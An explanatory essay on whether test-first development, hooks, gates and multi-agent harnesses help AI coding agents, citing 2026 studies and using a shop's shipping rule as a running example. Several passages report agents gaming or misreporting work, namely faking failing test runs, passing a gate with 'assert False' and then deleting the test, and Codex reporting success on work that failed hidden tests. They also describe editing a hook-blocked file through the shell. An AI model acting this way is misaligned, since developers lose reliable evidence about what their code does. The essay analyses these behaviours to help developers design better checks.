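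Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the software verification company Runtime Verification, make the same point in *The proof is in the spec* about agents that formalize code on their own. The head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 describe part of Anthropic's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, because writing a formal description forces the model to spell out its assumptions. But it doesn't show that the code is correct. A proof applies only to the description somebody has written, and as proofs get easier to produce, getting that description right becomes the hard part.

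Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work on its cryptographic proofs went into the definitions and the statements to prove, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. Reviewing these for a whole protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, but it was still much easier than checking every argument by hand.

The shop's theorem is short enough for the owner to read with a little help, but it has gaps. A function that shipped every order free would satisfy it, so the owner also needs a theorem for orders under 50 euros. Because `total` could mean the amount before or after coupons, the agent could prove both theorems and still write code that charges the wrong fee on the 55-euro order.

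## Is it enough to tell an agent to follow these practices?

A type checker rejects a bad line whatever instructions the agent has received. Test-first work, planning and small commits usually reach the agent only as text. The shop's owner might add this line to the project's instruction file:

```markdown
Before changing the fee code, write a test for the new behavior, run it and confirm that it fails.
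```

An agent may never load an instruction to follow these practices. It may load the instruction and ignore it, or obey it and write the same code it would have written anyway. Liang and colleagues recommend observing separately whether an instruction exists, whether the agent loads it, whether the agent obeys it, and whether obeying it helps.

### Getting the instruction to the agent

Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, and several other agents do the same with AGENTS.md. A rule kept elsewhere in the project may never reach the model. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, cites a study in which agents rarely looked up a project's contribution rules on their own. In a long session, even a loaded rule can be lost when the harness summarizes the conversation. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows how a hook can reinsert such rules after every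 summary.

Skills are less certain to load, because the agent usually decides when one is relevant. *Cortex* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the library of skills grows in stages. By the last stage, agents based on GPT-5 loaded almost none of the available skills. When the library held only the skills meant for the task, Codex loaded most of them and Claude Code loaded about one in seven.

The owner can avoid this by calling a skill by name. Moving everything into the file that always loads is riskier. Anthropic warns that Claude ignores parts of an instruction file that is too long, and advises deleting any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes.

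### How agents depart from test-driven development

Agents follow simple rules very well. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol extended projects whose existing code consistently contradicted a written rule. The rules covered small formatting details, such as how to write out an ID. The agents followed the rule and produced working code in 59 of 60 trials. Without guidance, they never chose the required format.

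Test-driven development is harder to follow. Böckeler lists the usual departures in *TDD inside the agent loop*.

| What the agent does | In the shop | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code first | It changes `shipping_fee`, then writes the test for 5000 cents | An expected answer that can't have come from the code |
| Skips or fakes the failing run | It writes the test and the code together and runs them once | Evidence that the test can fail |
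| Builds more than the test requires | While working on the 50-euro limit, it also adds the coupon rule | The red step for the coupon test, which passes at once |
| Hardly refactors | It leaves the whole checkout in one long function | Code that is easy to change later |

An agent usually has the full request from the beginning, so it has little reason to delay writing the coupon code until a test requires it. Böckeler also passes on a theory from Ivett Ördög, another developer, that training data contains vast numbers of finished functions but very few records of somebody building one test by test. Nobody has tested this theory, but it would explain why the agents were better at the parts of the cycle that show in finished code than at following the steps in order.

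The TDD rule applies in every cycle, so even rare lapses add up, whereas the ID rule describes the finished code and applies in one place. Lapses in TDD also aren't visible in the final code, so Böckeler had a second agent read the session transcripts to judge how well each run had followed the procedure.

An agent can also follow the wording of an instruction and miss its purpose. When Luu told agents to use formal methods, they mostly proved properties unrelated to whether the program was correct. The term TDD is also ambiguous. Of the published TDD skills that Liang and colleagues compared, two prescribe red, green and refactor, while another moves refactoring to a separate review.

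### Obedience without a gain

The best evidence that agents can follow instructions without doing better work comes from *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study of instruction files discussed in the survey by Liang and colleagues. The study tested Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex with two different models. The agents worked on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Each agent attempted every task without an instruction file and with one generated by a model. It also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file.

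The agents clearly read the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code when they had a file. But generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while raising the cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the share by 2.4%. None of these changes in solved tasks is statistically significant.

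*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reached the same result in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. It attributes the failures to a lack of coding skill, which more knowledge of the project doesn't fix. Both studies measure correctness, so a file could still be worth having for rules that no test checks, such as which package manager to use. Neither study isolates TDD instructions, but both show that an agent can run more tests without writing better code.

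Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested whether the content of the rules matters. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They picked issues that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts, so that rules could either raise or lower its success rate. Without rules, the agent solved 50.0% of them. It solved 63.8% with either carefully chosen or randomly drawn rules, and 56.9% with rules whose sentences the researchers had shuffled.

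The agent solved more issues with each of the seven sets of rules than without rules, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. Zhang and colleagues calculate that seven results in the same direction would be unlikely by chance. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but all seven use the same single run without rules. In another experiment on the same issues, the researchers ran the agent without rules three times, and it solved 60.3%. Two sets of rules did better than that, one did the same and four did worse. The study therefore gives little reason to think that rules help at all, and it is too small to show that their content doesn't matter.

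Zhang and colleagues also removed single rules from a set of 18 and reran 35 of the issues. The three rules whose removal clearly hurt performance were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". The four whose removal helped all told the agent to do something, such as read the existing test files. The researchers conclude that developers should prefer prohibitions. That would count against TDD instructions, which mostly prescribe steps, but the pattern disappears if changes of 10 points or less are ignored. In another comparison, rules about process and tools scored highest, though again not significantly.

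Obeying a rule can even do harm. Dhuri gave four agents a one-page rules file and 12 to 20 small programming projects each. One rule told them to do exactly what the task asked. Another told them to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request so that, for example, a shop doesn't charge a customer twice. The tasks didn't ask for these keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests barely changed. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Its own tests passed, so it often reported success on work that failed most of the hidden tests. Each agent ran only once per task, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's reading of the conflict between the two rules.

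### From a request to a gate

A developer who wants to do more than ask can take the decision to follow these practices away from the agent. The table lists ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What decides whether work goes on | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or instruction file | The agent | The agent ignores the rule |
| Skill | The agent, after loading more detailed steps | The agent never loads the skill |
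| Separate evaluator | Another model | The evaluator misjudges the work |
| Stop hook | A script | The script checks too little, or the harness overrides it |
| Fixed workflow | A program that schedules each phase | The agent completes a phase in name only |

In Claude Code, the `/goal` command sets up a separate evaluator. If the owner gives the goal that all checkout and invoice tests pass, the evaluator checks after each turn whether the goal is met, and the agent keeps working until it is. If the agent makes no progress, Claude Code eventually ends the run with the goal unmet.

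A Stop hook replaces the evaluator's judgment with a script. When the agent tries to finish, the script runs the tests, and if one fails, the agent has to continue. After eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn. Without a limit, an agent could run up costs forever on a test that can't pass, such as one that needs a payment provider's test server when that server is down. Because of this limit, an owner who leaves the agent alone overnight can't assume that a finished session means passing tests.

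The Stop hook also checks only the final state. An agent that wrote all its tests last will satisfy it. To enforce the order, the owner would need a hook that runs before each edit to `shipping.py`, with a script like this at its core:

```bash
if pytest -q test_shipping.py; then
  echo "Blocked: write a failing test first." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

If every test passes, the script ends with code 2. Claude Code then blocks the edit and gives the agent the message as the reason. The script would therefore block every edit in the refactor step, when all tests are supposed to pass. It also allows an edit after any test failure, even one caused by a misspelled function name. A hook covers only the actions it is attached to, and Anthropic warns that an agent barred from editing a file with its editing tools can still change it with a shell command.

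A fixed workflow can avoid the problem with refactoring because it keeps track of the phase. Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues (2026), in *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering*, propose one in which the model never writes to the project. It only submits changes, and a separate program, the engine, decides whether to apply them:

1. A planner divides the request into steps and states for each whether the tests should fail or pass.
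2. The model proposes a test. The engine runs it and accepts no production code until it has seen a failure.
3. The model proposes the code. The engine checks that the change fits the current phase and touches only permitted files, applies it and runs the tests.
4. If a test fails, the model gets up to three attempts at a repair. The engine stops sooner if the same failure comes back or the new attempt changes nothing of substance.
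5. The model may refactor once the tests pass. If a test then fails, the engine restores the previous version.

Hasanli and colleagues derived the rules from books by Beck and Robert C. Martin, concentrating on those that people tend to drop under deadline pressure. They admit that the rules are still enforced mostly through prompts, and that the engine verifies only part of the compliance. They mention early signs of fewer unstable retries but give no figures, so they haven't shown that enforcing TDD this way improves the code.

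There is better evidence that gates make agents follow other rules more often. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) built a tool that turns an instruction file into executable checks on commands, code style and project structure. Sharma tested GPT-5.2 on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite in three set-ups.

| Feedback to the agent | Final patches that broke no rule | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the instruction file | 67.0% | 53.0% |
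| Comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Results of the executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The 88.3% figure makes the tool look somewhat better than it is, because the same checks were used for feedback and scoring. The rise in solved issues doesn't have that weakness and is statistically significant. Extra rounds of work probably don't explain the rise, because the agent that received a second model's comments also had up to five rounds and solved no more issues than the agent without feedback. The second model's comments also led to more broken rules, which suggests caution about any gate that relies on a model's opinion.

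### One agent for tests, another for code

Anthropic suggests having one Claude session write the tests and another write the code to pass them. The test writer then has no code to copy an expected answer from, and Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote better tests under that condition. The harness can also give the two agents different permissions, so that the one writing the code can't edit the tests.

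This separates the agents' context windows, but the agents may still make the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues point out that agents with different role names may share a model or an incorrect specification. Suppose the owner's request mentions only the "order total", and each agent has a 10% chance of taking this to mean the amount before coupons. If the mistakes are independent, both agents misread the request in 1% of cases. Exactly one misreads it in 18% of cases, and the test then disagrees with the code, so it fails and exposes the problem. If both agents run on the same model and are misled by the same wording, they may both be wrong in almost 10% of cases and hardly ever disagree.

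A disagreement also has to reach somebody who can settle it. If the test writer got the coupon rule wrong and the coding agent's only job is to make the test pass, it will replace correct code with wrong code. Splitting the work helps more if the coding agent is given the owner's request and can report a conflict. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but it would still lack any information the owner left out.

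### What strict enforcement costs

Checks sometimes reject good work. When people reviewed a sample of the violations that Sharma's checks had flagged in existing code, about one in six was a false alarm. The tool is designed to apply unclear rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", which names a package manager for JavaScript, it blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that the developer should then write a clearer rule. With the checks, the agent solved 22 issues that it had failed with the instruction file alone, but it also failed 9 that it had solved before, and some of the changes in both directions will be due to chance.

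A limit on repair attempts can also stop work that might have succeeded. Three attempts are enough to fix a wrong comparison in `shipping_fee`, but perhaps not a fault that spans the checkout, the invoice and the discount code. Hasanli and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may restrict exploration in complex refactoring.

The gates also need maintenance. Sharma's tool generated 788 checks for 12 projects, about 66 per project. A check based on an outdated rule keeps blocking work until a developer corrects it, whereas an agent can ignore an outdated line in an instruction file. TDD instructions need upkeep too. Böckeler expects such a complex procedure to be more sensitive to a change of model than simpler instructions are.

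The agent also spends effort on passing the gate. In Sharma's experiment, tasks took 29% longer on average with the checks than with the instruction file alone, and in 10% of tasks the agent used up all five rounds of feedback. A badly chosen gate wastes that effort. For example, an agent that must show a failing test before renaming a variable can write `assert False`, rename the variable and delete the test. The gate records a failure followed by a pass, but the owner learns nothing about the shop from it.

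This is less of a problem when the gate checks a result the owner wants. A Stop hook that runs the owner's test for the 55-euro order with the coupon will reject the wrong fee, whatever sequence of steps the agent followed. It doesn't hinder refactoring and needs changing only when the shop's rule changes.

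## Do practices made for human programmers still pay off with stronger models?

A programmer who adds free shipping to the shop one test at a time benefits from going slowly. She has to keep only one rule in mind, and every passing test tells her that the checkout still works. An agent can read the shop's code in seconds and isn't nervous about breaking it. Several experienced developers now use this difference to argue against making agents work in such small steps:

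1. Small steps help people because people can attend to only a few things at once and are afraid of breaking working code.
2. Agents have different limits, such as a context window that fills up.
3. Each extra step costs an agent more turns and more tokens.
4. For an agent, the steps may therefore cost more than they return.

Böckeler's TDD runs did use several times as many tokens as the others. The claim that TDD serves to calm programmers and help them concentrate is harder to judge, because TDD is supposed to do more than that.

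### Giving up TDD after 25 years

In *Practices I Abandoned with Agents*, Tornhill (2026) writes that TDD was his default way of programming for 25 years and that he used to teach it. He regards it as a way to design software, with checking as a side benefit, and he liked always knowing which parts already worked. On one project he had four weeks to connect a simulator to a real radar station. His colleagues had set aside two weeks to get it running at the customer's site, but it worked within hours.

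When he began using agents in September 2025, he kept this method and had them build code in a tight loop, with passing unit tests as the sign of progress. It worked, but the only gain was perhaps faster coding, which had never been the bottleneck. It took him six to eight months to find another way of working. He now thinks that increments "optimized for human cognition" cancel many of the benefits of using an agent.

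Tornhill had cut back on TDD once before, when he switched to Clojure, a language in which a programmer can type an expression and see the result at once. He experimented that way and turned the working pieces into tests afterwards, though he kept TDD for maintenance. He had used TDD partly for fast feedback, and he needed it less once a tool provided feedback faster. An agent that can run code at any time similarly has less need of TDD for feedback.

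According to ChiYu 小艾's *Day 12｜AI 寫完再測，和先測再改有什麼差別？* (2026), Robert C. Martin, whose books promote TDD, has also relaxed his rules for agents. He no longer makes them alternate between a few lines of test and a few lines of code, and lets them finish a function before writing its tests. He still requires unit tests, coverage and mutation testing. *tdd in an agentic world* (marclove.pages.dev, 2026) calls forcing traditional TDD on agents "performative" because they write all the tests and the code together anyway, but warns that the risks of working without TDD remain.

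These are personal accounts, and *Software Practices from the Scrap Heap?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with them: most writing about software development suffers from survivor bias, because it records what worked for certain people in certain circumstances. That applies to Tornhill's account of giving up TDD as well as to the books that made TDD popular.

### What TDD still does when nobody is watching

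In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler asks which of her own reasons for using TDD still apply when an agent runs the cycle alone. She leaves out the benefits of simply having tests, such as protection against regressions.

| What TDD gives a person | What remains when the agent works alone |
|---|---|
| Expected answers that don't repeat the code | Perhaps a little; some agents still took the answer from the code |
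| Code that is easy to test | Unclear; her tasks were too simple to show it |
| Evidence that a test can fail | Little, because nobody checks why it failed |
| Better design | No sign of it; the design may even get worse |
| No unnecessary features | Little; the agent knows the whole request and builds ahead |
| Failures that are easy to trace | Doubtful; agents usually find the cause without small steps |
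| Confidence to go on | Lost, because the person hasn't taken the steps |

The table shows that human psychology explains only some of the reasons for these practices. An agent doesn't need confidence the way a programmer does, but it has the same need for an independent expected answer.

She now looks for other ways to get the same benefits. To keep the code easy to change, she suggests static analysis, regular reviews of its structure, and tracking how many files each change touches and how many tokens it uses. If each new shipping rule requires editing more files than the last, the design is probably getting worse.

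She has no clear answer for confidence, but she has tried a method called Approved Scenarios, which Ivett Ördög advocates. A test runner built for the application shows complete cases in a readable form, and a person confirms each result and freezes it. For example, the shop's owner might freeze the total for the 55-euro order with the 10-euro coupon at 49.90 euros. If a later change produced 45.00, the owner would have to approve the new total before it counted as correct. A person therefore still decides which results are correct, but the agent doesn't have to follow red, green and refactor.

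### Short, even steps

Research on human programmers also raises doubts about whether writing tests first matters, though it supports small steps. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) reports on 39 professionals who worked on three programming tasks during five-day workshops at two companies. A plug-in in the professionals' programming tool divided their work into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed. The researchers analyzed 82 records after removing incomplete ones.

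For each record, they measured the median length of a cycle, how much the lengths varied, the share of cycles that began with a test, and the share spent on refactoring. Suppose a programmer's cycles take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20 minutes. The median is 5 minutes. The cycles differ from that median by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 15 minutes. The median difference is 1 minute, so the work counts as steady despite one long cycle. If three of the five cycles began with a test, the test-first share is 60%.

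The researchers scored quality with their own acceptance tests, counting only the parts of a task that the programmer had tackled. Shorter and steadier cycles were associated with higher quality. The share of test-first cycles had no clear relationship with quality and was dropped from the final statistical model. In that model, each extra minute in the typical cycle was associated with a quality score about a third of a percentage point lower. Shortening cycles from 50 minutes to 8 would therefore add about 14 points, but going much below five minutes would add very little.

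This doesn't prove that short cycles cause better code. Nobody assigned the cycle lengths, so better programmers may work in shorter cycles. The final model also explained only about 12% of the variation in quality. The programmers knew all the requirements in advance, and writing a test first might help more when a requirement is still unclear, as with the shop's coupon rule.

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) compared writing each test before the code with writing it afterwards, in 12 experiments with 411 participants. Both groups worked in short cycles. The code-first group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were new to TDD, so the result is weak evidence about people with Tornhill's experience.

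Santos and colleagues also suggest why many older studies favored TDD. Those studies often compared it with waterfall development, in which all testing comes after the coding, without cycles. TDD may have done better because of its short cycles. Fucci and colleagues point to two earlier controlled experiments that kept the step size similar in both groups and also found no effect from writing tests before rather than after the code.

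### Do the human results apply to agents?

The result about order fits what Böckeler and Luu saw with agents, but the result about step size is harder to apply to them. Fucci and colleagues suggest that small steps improve a programmer's focus and flow, which have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Their advice to keep each cycle to five to ten minutes doesn't apply either, because an agent can write hundreds of lines in that time.

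Other reasons for small steps don't depend on human psychology. Small steps make faults easier to find, and the models that Feng and colleagues tested did better when they received the requirements in stages. But those stages were much larger than a single failing test.

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, varied the size of the steps more directly. (This is a different group from the one behind the survey of tests and language models.) Their agents built 20 web applications. A model first turned the requirements into tests for a user to review, and a testing agent later carried them out in a browser. The coding agents received this feedback in three ways:

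- **Incremental:** The agent built one feature at a time, and the harness reran all the tests that had passed before.
- **Whole project:** The agent built the entire application, and the harness then ran all the tests and asked for repairs.
- **Agentic:** The agent had the same tools but decided for itself when to use them.

With sufficiently capable models, this feedback raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points over agents without it. Highly capable models did best when they decided for themselves when to test. Building everything first and then repairing it gave the best value for money in most configurations. So strong models gained a lot from tests, but they didn't need the harness to make them build one feature at a time. This is the best experimental support for Tornhill's position, though it comes from a small set of new applications.

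### Anthropic's harness of March 2026

An engineer at Anthropic ran into the same question in March 2026 while getting Claude to build complete applications without human help. His harness, designed around Claude Opus 4.5, had three agents:

- The **planner** expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It left out most technical details, because a wrong one would affect everything built on it.
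- The **generator** built one feature at a time in rounds called sprints.
- The **evaluator** clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator had to deal with the reported faults.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to check it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. In the shop, they might agree that a 50-euro order ships free in both the checkout and the invoice. This resembles test-first work on the scale of a whole feature, but the agreement doesn't have to be a failing test.

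The engineer gave the harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games. The planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the third sprint had 27 criteria. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its game didn't respond to any input. The code connecting them to the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this.

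The engineer could play the game built with the harness, but it still had faults, including a character that overlapped with a platform and a wall too high to jump over. The harness run cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's.

Each setup was run once, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The run with the planner, sprints and evaluator also had a much larger budget, so their effect can't be separated from the effect of the extra spending. A single agent told to play the game before finishing might have found the dead controls for far less money.

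The engineer then tried to make the harness cheaper. When he removed many parts at once, the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which plans more carefully and can work for longer. He dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only at the end of the build. He kept the planner, because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

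The new version built a music production program in about four hours for $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found important gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything. But the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably alone, and was worth using only near the limit of what the model could do.

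This shows that a strong model can work for hours without sprints but still leave out things that the specification requires. It doesn't prove that sprints had become useless, because the engineer didn't report also building the music program with them.

### Constraints that go stale

The engineer concludes that every part of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". A better model can make the assumption false, and the constraint then costs money without preventing errors. Anthropic had already seen this with context resets, which restart the agent with an empty context window and notes on the work so far. The resets kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from ending its work too early, but Anthropic called them "dead weight" with Opus 4.5.

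The same idea applies to the constraints that the shop's owner might impose:

| Constraint | What it assumes | How the owner could test this |
|---|---|---|
| One failing test at a time | The agent can't handle several requirements together | Let it build the whole feature and run held-out tests |
| A commit after every small change | The agent will need to go back | Count how often it returns to an earlier commit |
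| A type check before each commit | The agent makes type errors that it wouldn't notice | Count how often the check finds one |
| Approval of the plan | The agent doesn't know what the owner wants | See whether it asks about the coupon |

Plan approval differs from the other practices because a more capable model still can't look up a decision that the owner hasn't made. The model may get better at noticing that the coupon rule is missing, but someone still has to choose the rule. Commits also help the reviewer, so an owner may want to keep them even if the agent never goes back to an earlier one.

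Wider comparisons suggest that as models get stronger, constraints lose value on some tasks and gain it on others. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple harness with a complex one on ten open-weight models. On issue repair, the complex harness helped strong models less than weak ones. In public results on SWE-bench Verified, one elaborate harness likewise added 13.6 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. On more open-ended work, such as generating a whole program, only capable models could reliably use the complex harness.

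Some of the steadiest gains from a harness came from structured tools for reading and editing files, and from subagents for specific jobs such as comparing a program's behavior with the expected behavior. Compressing the context or using general subagents for jobs such as writing code could make the results worse.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers an explanation for the shrinking gains. Further training, after a model's initial training on text, may teach it to do what harnesses used to do, such as recovering from a failed step or deciding when a result is good enough. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for future work.

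Retesting a constraint is hard because results vary from run to run. Suppose a rule raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 90%. If a developer tries ten tasks with the rule and ten similar ones without it, the runs without it will do at least as well about 38% of the time, so the developer could easily drop a useful rule. A small team may learn more from counting how often a check catches a real error, since that doesn't require a second group of runs.

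### From "tests first" to "any check"

Anthropic's own advice has moved in this direction. In February 2025, Catherine Wu of Anthropic said, in a remark that Willison quotes, that the company often asked Claude to write tests first because it was "really good at test driven development". Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide to the agent of that name, described a favorite workflow for changes that are easy to verify:

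1. Ask Claude to write tests from expected inputs and outputs.
2. Have it run them and confirm that they fail.
3. Commit the tests.
4. Have it write code until they pass, without changing the tests.
5. Commit the code.

By August 2026, the guide's main advice was to give Claude any check it could run, with tests as only the first example. Anthropic still recommends starting bug fixes with a failing test.

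The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 guide already said that Claude performs best with "a clear target to iterate against" and listed a visual design as an alternative to a test. The guide also recommended telling Claude explicitly that it was doing TDD, to guard against a weakness of the models of the time, which was writing fake implementations for features that didn't exist yet. The newer advice keeps the target and leaves more of the procedure to the model. Anthropic published no measurements with either version, so its change of emphasis is weak evidence that test-first work has stopped helping.

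Agents have also reduced the work that some old practices require. Alderson used to be skeptical of TDD, partly because teams spent a lot of time testing features they later deleted. He changed his mind once agents could write the tests. But because agents write code so quickly, waiting for slow tests now takes up a larger share of development time. The shop's owner might therefore run fast tests on every change and the slow ones, which place an order in a browser, less often.

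### People still have to answer for the code

*Agents Should Do TDD* (tddbuddy.pages.dev), a reply to Tornhill, denies that TDD was ever mainly about people. It argues that small tests and small changes guide any search for correct code, whether by an experienced programmer or an agent. The experiments with agents so far don't support this claim about results. Böckeler and Luu found no consistent gain from asking agents to work this way.

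One reason to keep these practices is that people remain part of the process even if they no longer type the code. A developer quoted in *Fragments* built a system of nearly 13,000 lines with Claude Code, and for most features he insisted that the agent go through the red, green and refactor steps of TDD "with me". He says this made the work sustainable instead of chaotic. His account supports TDD as a way for a person to follow and steer the work, a benefit that is lost when the agent runs the cycle alone.

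Laycock (2026), in *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, points out that building software isn't the same as having it work in production. If a shop overcharges a thousand customers, its owner has to explain the error and refund them, however capable the agent was. This supports practices that help a person decide and check quickly, such as a plan with its open questions at the top, expected results that the owner has confirmed, and commits small enough to read. The argument doesn't extend to a long series of red-green test steps that nobody looks at.

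Reviewing early may be the best use of a person's limited time. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI research team at the communications company Infobip puts most of its human effort into research and planning, then delegates more to agents as the work matures. The team had seen early errors grow in later phases, and found that correcting finished code could make it bloated and fragile. These findings come from the team's own experience, and it says the lack of any way to measure such a workflow is an open problem.

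Some developers have stopped reviewing most code. McCreary (2026) describes this change in *I don't write code anymore*. In early 2026, he wrote the tests himself and let AI make them pass. By spring, AI wrote the tests too and he reviewed them. In October he reported that AI writes and reviews everything and that he barely looks at code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) also holds that coding agents replace human inspection. If they are right, small commits lose much of their value to a reviewer, but the expected results matter more because they are the last part of the process that depends on human judgment.

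### Longer tasks use up the gains

Stronger models also get larger jobs, which can cancel out their greater reliability. If a new model gets 99% of its steps right, its chance of completing a 100-step job without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An older model that gets 95% of its steps right has about the same chance, 36%, on a 20-step job. The new model does five times as much work, but that work needs checks about as much as before.

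Anthropic says that an independent check, such as a review by a second agent, matters more the longer Claude works unattended. The engineer who used three agents expects that parts of a harness will still be useful as models improve, but for harder tasks.

Runnable checks and commits that preserve a working state matter more on longer tasks, because a fault found after four hours may have a lot of code built on top of it. The length of a task doesn't determine how often the agent should stop to check. The Anthropic engineer had the evaluator check every feature when using Opus 4.5, but wait until the build was finished when using Opus 4.6. The shop owner might let a strong agent build the whole shipping rule in one go, then run every test before the agent starts on gift-wrapping.
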